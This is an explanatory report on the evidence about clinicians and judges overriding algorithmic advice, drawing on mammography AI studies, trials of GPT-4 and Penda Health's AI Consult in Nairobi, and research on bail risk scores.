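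Every 1,000 AI flags led to 46 recalls, which found about 10 cancers, while every 1,000 flags from a single radiologist led to 142 recalls, which found about 5. These figures don't show that the doctors dismissed too many of the AI's flags, because the 22% describes only the flags they acted on. If they picked out the few AI flags with an obvious abnormality and dismissed the rest, the percentage would be high even if none of the other 954 women had cancer. The researchers planned to settle this by counting the cancers that later appeared in women whose flags the doctors had dismissed.

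A large share of high AI scores belong to healthy women. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* draws on 129,385 screening examinations at a Norwegian hospital and treats the top 5% of scores, about 6,470 examinations, as high risk. Doctors diagnosed 947 cancers in the whole set, either at screening or before the next screening. Even if all 947 had received high scores, at least 85% of the high scores would have been false alarms. The researchers reviewed women with high scores who were still free of cancer after two more rounds of screening.

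Radiologists have also used worse software. According to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, earlier computer-aided detection systems did well in experiments but in practice led to more recalls and biopsies without finding more cancers.

### Interval cancers that AI found afterwards

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screenings, after radiologists read the earlier scan as normal. Interval cancers don't necessarily show what is lost when radiologists ignore AI, even though radiologists didn't act on the earlier scans. One widely reported figure comes from *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Researchers ran an AI on the earlier scans of 224 women with interval cancers, and it marked the correct site in 73 of them (32.6%).

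The radiologists who read those scans had no AI output to reject, so none of the 73 was an override. They might have accepted or dismissed the AI's marks if they had seen them at the time.

They would have had to find those marks among many false ones. In the same study, the AI wrongly flagged about 14% of the scans of women without cancer whom radiologists had correctly cleared. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 10 of whom will develop an interval cancer. The AI would mark the right spot for about three of the 10, and would also flag about 1,400 women without cancer. Radiologists could not recall all the flagged women, so they would dismiss most of the flags and probably some of the three correct ones.

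Many interval cancers are also hard to see even when a radiologist knows where to look. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed 119 Swiss cases and found visible signs of cancer on only 31.1% of the earlier mammograms. The proportion was higher in a US study, *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), where reviewers classed 43% of 148 cancers as reading errors or as having faint signs that called for action. The AI gave a high risk score to about 90% of the cancers in those two groups.

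*How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 interval cancers in Norway whose earlier mammograms had the AI's highest risk score. The AI had marked the correct site in 78% of them. But in only 21% was the mark correct and did reviewers, who knew about the cancer, think signs of it might have been visible at screening. In the other 57%, the mark was also correct, but a radiologist who looked there would probably have seen little to justify a recall.

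AI can also mark the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that an AI correctly located 35% of 46 interval cancers and marked the wrong site in another 24%. A radiologist who followed one of those marks to the wrong site might have recalled the woman and still missed the cancer.

An alert as selective as the German one, which covered the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, would flag few interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that 8.1% of interval cancers in Norway were in the top 1% of AI scores and 38% were in the top 10%. A programme could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but each alert would then be less likely to be right, and radiologists would have more reason to dismiss it.

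### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial counted interval cancers among women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,915 women. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and helped them detect suspicious areas.

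There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That is about 82 cancers against 93, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and the interval's upper limit, 18% worse, meets that test. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

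Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a difference less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. These results are good evidence that the whole arrangement works at least about as well as standard reading.

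The two interval-cancer rates can't show how many interval cancers followed a radiologist's dismissal of a correct AI mark, because both groups' totals include cancers that no AI would have marked. The number can't exceed the AI group's total of 82 interval cancers, or 1.55 per 1,000 women screened. If the AI marked the right spot in a third of those cases, as it did in the study of 224 cancers, the number would be about 27, or 0.5 per 1,000. Cancers that went unnoticed until the next screening would add to that.

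## Language-model advice in written test cases and in Nairobi clinics

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and reply in ordinary sentences. A doctor who consults a chatbot has to describe the patient and ask a question, whereas a mammography alert appears whether or not the radiologist asks for it. The quality of the chatbot's answer depends partly on what the doctor types. When doctors with a chatbot do worse than the model does alone, they may have rejected good advice or never received it.

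### GPT-4 and the doctors who could consult it

In an early trial in late 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, while the rest had only the references.

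For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the answers. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 three times themselves. Its median score was 92%, and it outscored the doctors without GPT-4 by an estimated 16 points (2 to 30).

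The doctors seem to have underused GPT-4's advice, since they would apparently have gained about 16 points by copying its answers. All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had consulted the model, so a failure to consult it can't explain the result. In an article by Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, Goh names physicians' trust as a fundamental element of better teamwork between doctors and AI.

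But the doctors may not have seen the GPT-4 answers that scored 92%. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 in advance and gave it the full text of each case. The doctors could type whatever they liked, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used the model at most once before. If a doctor asked only what causes a lacy purple rash, GPT-4 would list causes without diagnosing the case, so the doctor would have no diagnosis to override.

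The scoring may also have favoured the model. The final diagnosis was worth at most two points. Most of the other points were for listing alternatives, findings and next steps, and blank answers earned none. GPT-4 can write full lists in seconds, whereas the doctors who used it spent a median of under nine minutes on each case. The estimate for GPT-4 alone comes from only 18 answers to six cases, which is why its confidence interval is so wide.

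*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. It offers three untested explanations: doctors may have prompted the model poorly, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. Greater trust in the model would not help a doctor who asked it the wrong question.

### Later trials with written cases

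In another trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The 92 doctors decided what to do for a patient, such as whether to treat, test or wait, as information arrived in stages. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), though they took about two minutes longer per case. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length cut the gain to 3.7 points. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, warns that differences in the task, the available information, the scoring or how doctors used the model could explain why the two trials' results differ.

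Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 new doctors on the same six cases as the first trial, using the same scoring scale. This time the doctors pasted the whole case into a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a partner. The model gave its own analysis, then compared it with the doctor's, listing where they agreed and disagreed and criticising each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the model's analysis before forming their own, and others answered first and then revised.

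| | Diagnosis (2024) | Patient care (2025) | Diagnosis (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50 | 92 | 70 |
| Score without the model | 74% | 35.7% | 75% |
| Score with the model | 76% | 43.0% | 85% if the model went first, 82% if the doctor did |
| Model alone | 92% | 43.7% | 87% |

The 2024 scores are medians and the others are means. The abstract of the 2026 study gives the model's own score as 90%, which appears to be its median of 89.5%.

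Doctors in the 2026 trial scored only two to five points below the model alone, a gap that could be due to chance. Since they all saw a full answer to the case, much of the 2024 gap may have come from doctors failing to get good advice out of GPT-4. But the two trials are only loosely comparable, because different doctors took part and those in the 2026 trial had more experience with chatbots.

The gain for doctors who answered first is also less certain than it looks. Everett and colleagues compared these doctors' final answers with their first attempts, and some might have improved just by looking at the case again. After the doctors consulted the model, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

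Doctors who answered before seeing the model's advice also received different advice. In a sample of cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but 3% of the time when the model had, even though the researchers had instructed the model to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who seems to accept such advice may therefore only be agreeing with their own opinion, repeated by the model.

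### AI Consult and its coloured alerts

In written cases, someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. The best evidence from real consultations comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship, and who usually has no doctor to consult.

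Penda's first language-model aid, introduced in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and that many ignored advice that was correct and practical. Penda then built a version called AI Consult, which runs in the background on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Each time the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to the model and shows one of three signals:

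- Green means the model found no problem, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and the clinician can choose whether to open the advice.
- Red means a serious concern, and the advice pops up. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but doesn't have to follow it.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the advice helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

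Penda tracked how often clinicians acted on the most serious alerts by calculating the share of visits "left in red", in which the last signal in at least one section of the record was red. If a clinician removes an unnecessary antibiotic after a red alert, the software checks the notes again and the signal will probably turn yellow or green. If the clinician changes nothing, the visit is left in red.

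The measure counts a visit as left in red if the clinician deliberately overrode the alert, closed it without reading it, or never saw it because it failed to appear. A clinician can also sometimes clear a red alert by writing fuller notes, without changing the patient's care.

### The 2025 rollout

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers knew which ones those clinicians would have seen. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579. The larger total probably comes from two swapped digits, since OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives one group as 20,859 visits where the paper has 20,589.

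At the start, clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found most of them sound. OpenAI says clinicians often ignored them because they didn't realise how important the alerts were. There were also technical faults: the advice arrived too late to be useful when many clinicians used the software at once, and some alerts were inappropriate, such as those for failing to record a child's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely measure.

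Penda fixed these problems in the first month. From March it also coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, and showed each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The first signal in a section also became less likely to be red, which suggests clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before the software pointed them out.

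To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it and 12.7% fewer treatment errors. In the first month the reductions had been 6.4% and 4.3%, and both could have been due to chance.

Korom and colleagues treat this change as evidence that the coaching worked. It probably did help, but Penda improved the software in the same weeks, and no group had the improved software without the coaching. The change could also be partly due to chance. If the tool's true effect had been the same in both periods, the probability of a gap this large would be about 7% for treatment errors and 18% for diagnostic errors, calculated from the published confidence intervals. For errors in ordering tests, the tool's estimated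 benefit was slightly larger before the coaching.

Reviewers found treatment errors in about 57 of every 100 visits without the tool (calculated from the published reductions). With the tool, clinicians avoided about two of those errors in the first month and about seven later. If the whole improvement came from clinicians seeing and acting on more alerts, then missing or ignoring alerts in the first month allowed about five treatment errors per 100 visits.

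An error in this study was a low rating of the written record and didn't necessarily mean that a patient came to harm. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When staff telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients gave an answer.

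The calls may also have been a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than patients whose medicines were all appropriate (12.3%). A patient who wants an antibiotic for a cold may be happier with a clinician who ignores the alert against prescribing it.

### How often a red alert meant an error

The physicians' ratings also roughly indicate how often the alerts were right. The table groups visits by the last signal in that part of the record and shows the share in which reviewers found an error. It includes visits in which the clinician never saw the signals.

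| Part of the record | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Red signals about diagnosis and treatment were clearly informative, but reviewers found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits with a red signal for diagnosis. For tests, the colour did not indicate whether there was an error, so clinicians probably lost little by ignoring those alerts. A third of treatment plans that ended in green still had an error.

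Responding to the alerts also took time. Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes per patient, compared with 13.0 for those without it. Most of the extra time went to visits with many alerts. A clinician with a full waiting room might reasonably close an alert about missing details in the history.

### Two deaths during the rollout

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven from the group with AI Consult and five from the group without it. Reviewers concluded that following the software's advice might have prevented or reduced harm in six of the cases (three from each group), including two in which the patient died.

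One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician had access to the tool. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the baby's breathing. But this was early in the first month, when red alerts didn't appear reliably and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw the advice.

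The other was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the group without the tool and did not see the alerts.

Neither death is therefore a proven case of a clinician overriding the advice. The first may have been a software failure, and the second would count as a harm from not having the tool. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which may have biased them. They found no report in which the advice itself caused harm, though in three cases the software missed a problem it should have caught.

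OpenAI, which sells access to GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse and report it. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. The company also advised Penda on developing AI Consult and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Those physicians didn't know which visits had involved the tool, which limits possible bias in their ratings. But OpenAI still has an interest in how the study presents its results, including the claim that the main obstacle is now putting models to use in real clinics, not the quality of the models.

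### The 2026 randomised trial

A second study of AI Consult was funded more independently and used a stronger measure of patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no part in designing, analysing or reporting the study.

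Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, rated the model's advice and judged whether the clinician's response was justified. The table combines the panel's two favourable ratings of the advice into one category and its two unfavourable ratings into another, using the counts in the trial's flow diagram.

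| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Clinician's response judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

Clinicians had some ability to recognise bad advice. They rejected 40% of the unsafe or inappropriate advice outright, compared with 22% of the good advice. But good advice outnumbered bad by about 22 to 1, so they rejected 206 good recommendations and only 17 bad ones. Assuming every rejection of good advice was a mistake, clinicians would have had to reject bad advice at more than 22 times the rate for good advice, rather than 1.8 times, for their rejections to do more good than harm.

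The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. In about two-thirds of these (487 of 716), the clinician had followed part of the advice, so 71.6% is not the share of alerts that clinicians wrongly dismissed. A response could be counted as unjustified if, for example, the clinician gave the recommended medicine but skipped a recommended test.

Some of the panel's judgments are also hard to reconcile. Of the 232 outright rejections, 26 concerned advice that the panel had rated neutral, unsafe or inappropriate, yet it approved only 18 rejections. The panel may also not have known why a clinician rejected the advice. For example, the clinician may not have recorded that a patient paying in cash refused a test because of its price.

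Advice can also be appropriate when the clinician has made no serious mistake. A suggestion to measure a child's breathing rate again is usually sensible, but skipping it rarely harms the child. This may be why the panel approved nearly 92% of the advice, while reviewers in the earlier study found diagnostic errors in fewer than half of the visits with a red signal for diagnosis. Njeri told NPR that the advice is helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. If many of the 206 rejected recommendations were sound but unimportant, rejecting them did little harm.

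### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

The panel also rated notes from 2,000 visits without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the software lets clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from the model's text. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear change in how clinicians prescribed malaria drugs or antibiotics for fever, or in how they treated high blood pressure and malnutrition.

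The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool.

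The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where more patients were seen with the tool, perhaps because their patients are sicker or poorer, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

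In an invented example, a tool reduces the rate of treatment failure by a quarter at each of two clinics. At the first, treatment fails for 3% of 1,000 patients with the tool and 4% of 400 without it. At the second, it fails for 0.75% of 400 patients with the tool and 1% of 1,000 without it. But in total there are 33 failures among the 1,400 patients with the tool and 26 among the 1,400 without it, because most of the patients with the tool attended the first clinic, where treatment fails more often.

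The adjusted estimate is the better guide because it compares patients within clinics and allows for differences between clinicians. It favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only about 12 failures per clinic and the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

News reports can give opposite impressions depending on which figure they use. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR reports a 23% decrease in failures. Both say the difference was not statistically significant.

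The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and the confidence interval narrowly excludes an effect that large. It also excludes an increase of more than 8% in the odds of failure. The result is consistent with the tool having prevented a substantial share of failures or none.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or about a quarter of all failures, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Running the model costs four cents per patient, so at that rate preventing each failure would cost about $8, not counting building and maintaining the software. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

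The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, at nearly the same clinics. If some clinicians in the control group had already used AI Consult for weeks, they may have kept the habits they learned from it.

### Why the trial can't measure the cost of ignoring advice

As in the sepsis and kidney-injury trials, the researchers randomised who saw the alerts, not who followed them, so the result can't show how much greater the benefit to patients would have been if clinicians had followed more of the advice. A trial could measure this by giving every clinician the tool and randomly assigning some to coaching or another intervention that raises adherence.

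Clinicians acted on about half of the red-alert advice, by a rough calculation that counts each partly followed alert as half followed. If the same was true of the other alerts, the advice they followed prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, and the advice they ignored was equally useful, then ignoring it allowed about five more failures per 1,000. But if the tool prevented no failures at all, which the confidence interval allows, ignoring the rest may have done no harm. Even if the tool did help, five is probably too high, because clinicians are likely to have acted on the advice that mattered most.

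## Bail judges who override risk scores

The Nairobi trial could not show what would have happened if clinicians had followed more of the advice. Economists can estimate the equivalent for US bail judges because chance largely determines which judge hears a case, and some judges release many more defendants than others.

### What the judge decides and what the score predicts

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. The judge may ask only for a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require money as a guarantee, or keep the defendant in jail. The aim is to ensure that defendants come back to court and commit no crimes in the meantime, so the judge has to predict how each one would behave if released.

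*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who faced drug, gun and traffic charges in 2018. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and jailed defendants are more likely to plead guilty.

A pretrial risk score estimates the chance of misconduct, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Many scores are simple sums of points. Under the one Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, defendants got 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending. They got 2 points each for past misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a settled local address. Someone with all four had 13 points, the top of the moderate range. If that person also had a past felony conviction, it added one more point and made them high-risk.

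Pretrial risk scores are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools. The lowest is close to the first Epic sepsis model's AUC of 0.63.

Researchers can observe misconduct only among defendants whom judges released, a problem called selective labels. Judges have the same gap in their own experience, because they may hear about it when they release someone dangerous but never find out when they detain someone harmless.

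### The New York simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. They then simulated a court that detained the defendants the model rated riskiest. They estimated that such a court could reduce crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. They found similar results in national data.

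"Crime" in these estimates mainly means missed court dates. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, explains that the model predicted failure to appear, the only legal basis for release decisions in the city's non-felony cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to test the model without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 12 miss court, and stricter judges release 80, of whom 10 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 90 and use the model to pick 10 more to detain. If 5 of those 10 were among the 12 who missed court, then 7 of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with 10 of the 80 released by the stricter judges. The test works because the researchers know how all 90 behaved, but it only covers cases where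 the model is used to detain more people than the lenient judges did.

The headline estimates also require outcomes for defendants whom the judges detained but the model would release. The researchers assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption makes the model look better than it is if judges had good unrecorded reasons for detaining people. The simulation also assumes that judges cared only about the outcome the model predicted and that the court would follow the model in every case. It leaves out decisions about whether to set bail and how much.

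No New York judge saw the model, so, as in the study of heart-attack tests, none of their errors were overrides. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges react to irrelevant details as if they were informative. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

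### How to compare a judge with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who saw an algorithm's advice. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The version published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 has the same main findings.

Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also included the algorithm's recommendation, which was detention only for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. The rest of the report included facts the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge, homelessness and signs of mental illness. Judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing,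 which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. Because the algorithm recommended release so often, slightly more than half of the overrides detained someone it had recommended releasing. In about 8% of cases, a pretrial officer had also urged the judge to depart from the algorithm's recommendation, nearly always to detain the defendant, so some overrides followed another official's advice.

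A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may see more misconduct simply because more people are free. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare the result with releasing the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient or strict than the algorithm but ranks defendants the same way will match it, so a judge can do better or worse only by choosing different people to release.

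This comparison requires outcomes for defendants whom the judge detained but the algorithm would have released. To estimate them, the researchers rely on the court's rota. Within a given kind of shift, the rota makes it largely chance which judge gets which defendants, so the judges see similar people on average.

Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants below a certain risk score, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90%, and 15% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through those two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, so 14% is the estimated misconduct rate if a judge released everyone in the group. The judges may differ in their skill at choosing whom to release, but that skill makes no difference when everyone is released.

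The researchers fitted such a line through the results of all 62 judges. They repeated this for a range of score cut-offs and joined the estimates to show how much misconduct would occur under the algorithm at any release rate. At low scores the line needs little extension, because some judges released everyone or nearly everyone. They then compared each judge with the algorithm and adjusted for luck, because a judge with only a few hundred cases can look good or bad by chance.

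Most of the information here comes from differences between judges. Without them, the researchers would have had to allow for the possibility that all or none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### How much misconduct the overrides allowed

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been if the algorithm had decided at the same release rates (standard error 0.5), a 15% increase relative to the average rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

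The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is much better established than the estimate that 69% did worse than chance. The standard errors are 6.1 and 14.1 points respectively, so the share who did worse than chance could be as low as about 40%. The 90% figure also barely changed in a more cautious version of the analysis, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. In that version, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

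The table compares the judges' decisions with two simple alternatives. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Policy | Released per 100 defendants | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 83 | 15.9% | 13.2 |
| Follow every recommendation | 84.5 | 13.8% | 11.7 |
| Release everyone | 100 | 14.7% | 14.7 |

By these figures, following every recommendation would have prevented about 1.5 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants while releasing slightly more people. The judges overrode about 18 recommendations per 100 defendants, so roughly one extra case of misconduct occurred for every 12 overrides. In the Boston intensive care units, by comparison, about one extra drug event occurred for every 94 overrides.

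Angelova and colleagues calculate that automating the decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, a benefit worth about $2.8 million. They also point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate from 15.9% to 14.7% and free about 1,950 more people a year. They estimate that those people would gain about $58 million in earnings and government benefits.

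Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%, but raise total misconduct from 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants. The rate would fall because the judges apparently detained lower-risk people than they released. The figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. But this depends on the 14.7% estimate, which has a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the true figure were 15.9%, the judges as a group would have done exactly as well as choosing at random.

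The city's algorithm was a simple points system. The researchers found that a machine-learning model like the one from New York would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points and raised the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override less often than the others, and they were no more likely to have long experience, a law degree or a particular political affiliation. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but no other background characteristic predicted performance. Since the researchers tested eight characteristics and the police result is only just statistically significant, it could be due to chance.

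The better and weaker judges used the algorithm's inputs, such as past arrests and probation, in nearly the same way. The researchers therefore think the two groups differed in how they used private information, meaning facts that the judges had and the algorithm did not. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release defendants whose reports noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

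The weaker judges may also have reacted more to unrelated news. Over the four shifts after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and rose by 0.2 points among the better ones. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2, so the difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Across all judges, the drop was clear (5.4 points, standard error 1.7), and the misconduct rate hardly changed.

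In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker ones reported giving more weight to race. Court records fit this pattern, since the weaker judges required money bail 9.9 percentage points more often. The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim.

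Because of these conditions, the better judges may not have been better at prediction. If drug treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of their advantage came from the conditions they set rather than from whom they chose to release. That would still be a good reason to leave the decision to them, but the algorithm could match them if the court attached the same conditions to the releases the algorithm recommended.

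A court can't easily limit overrides to its best judges either, because estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Judges' performance does persist somewhat. When a judge's early cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's, the judge's rate in later cases averaged 0.69 points above the algorithm's (standard error 0.27).

### Aims that the score leaves out

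Angelova and colleagues count an override as a loss if it leads to more misconduct, but the judge may have assessed the risk correctly and had another goal. One judge might release a single mother despite her high score because jail would leave her children without a parent. Another might think the score is unfair to Black defendants.

The researchers first reply that the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the court tells them so explicitly. But judges can legitimately pursue several aims at sentencing, and the researchers accept that their method would be hard to apply there.

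Matching release rates also deals with part of the objection. A judge who thinks detention does great harm will release more people, and the comparison allows for that. Judges do worse in it when they release the same number of people but choose riskier ones.

The researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, since judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. By this measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crime.

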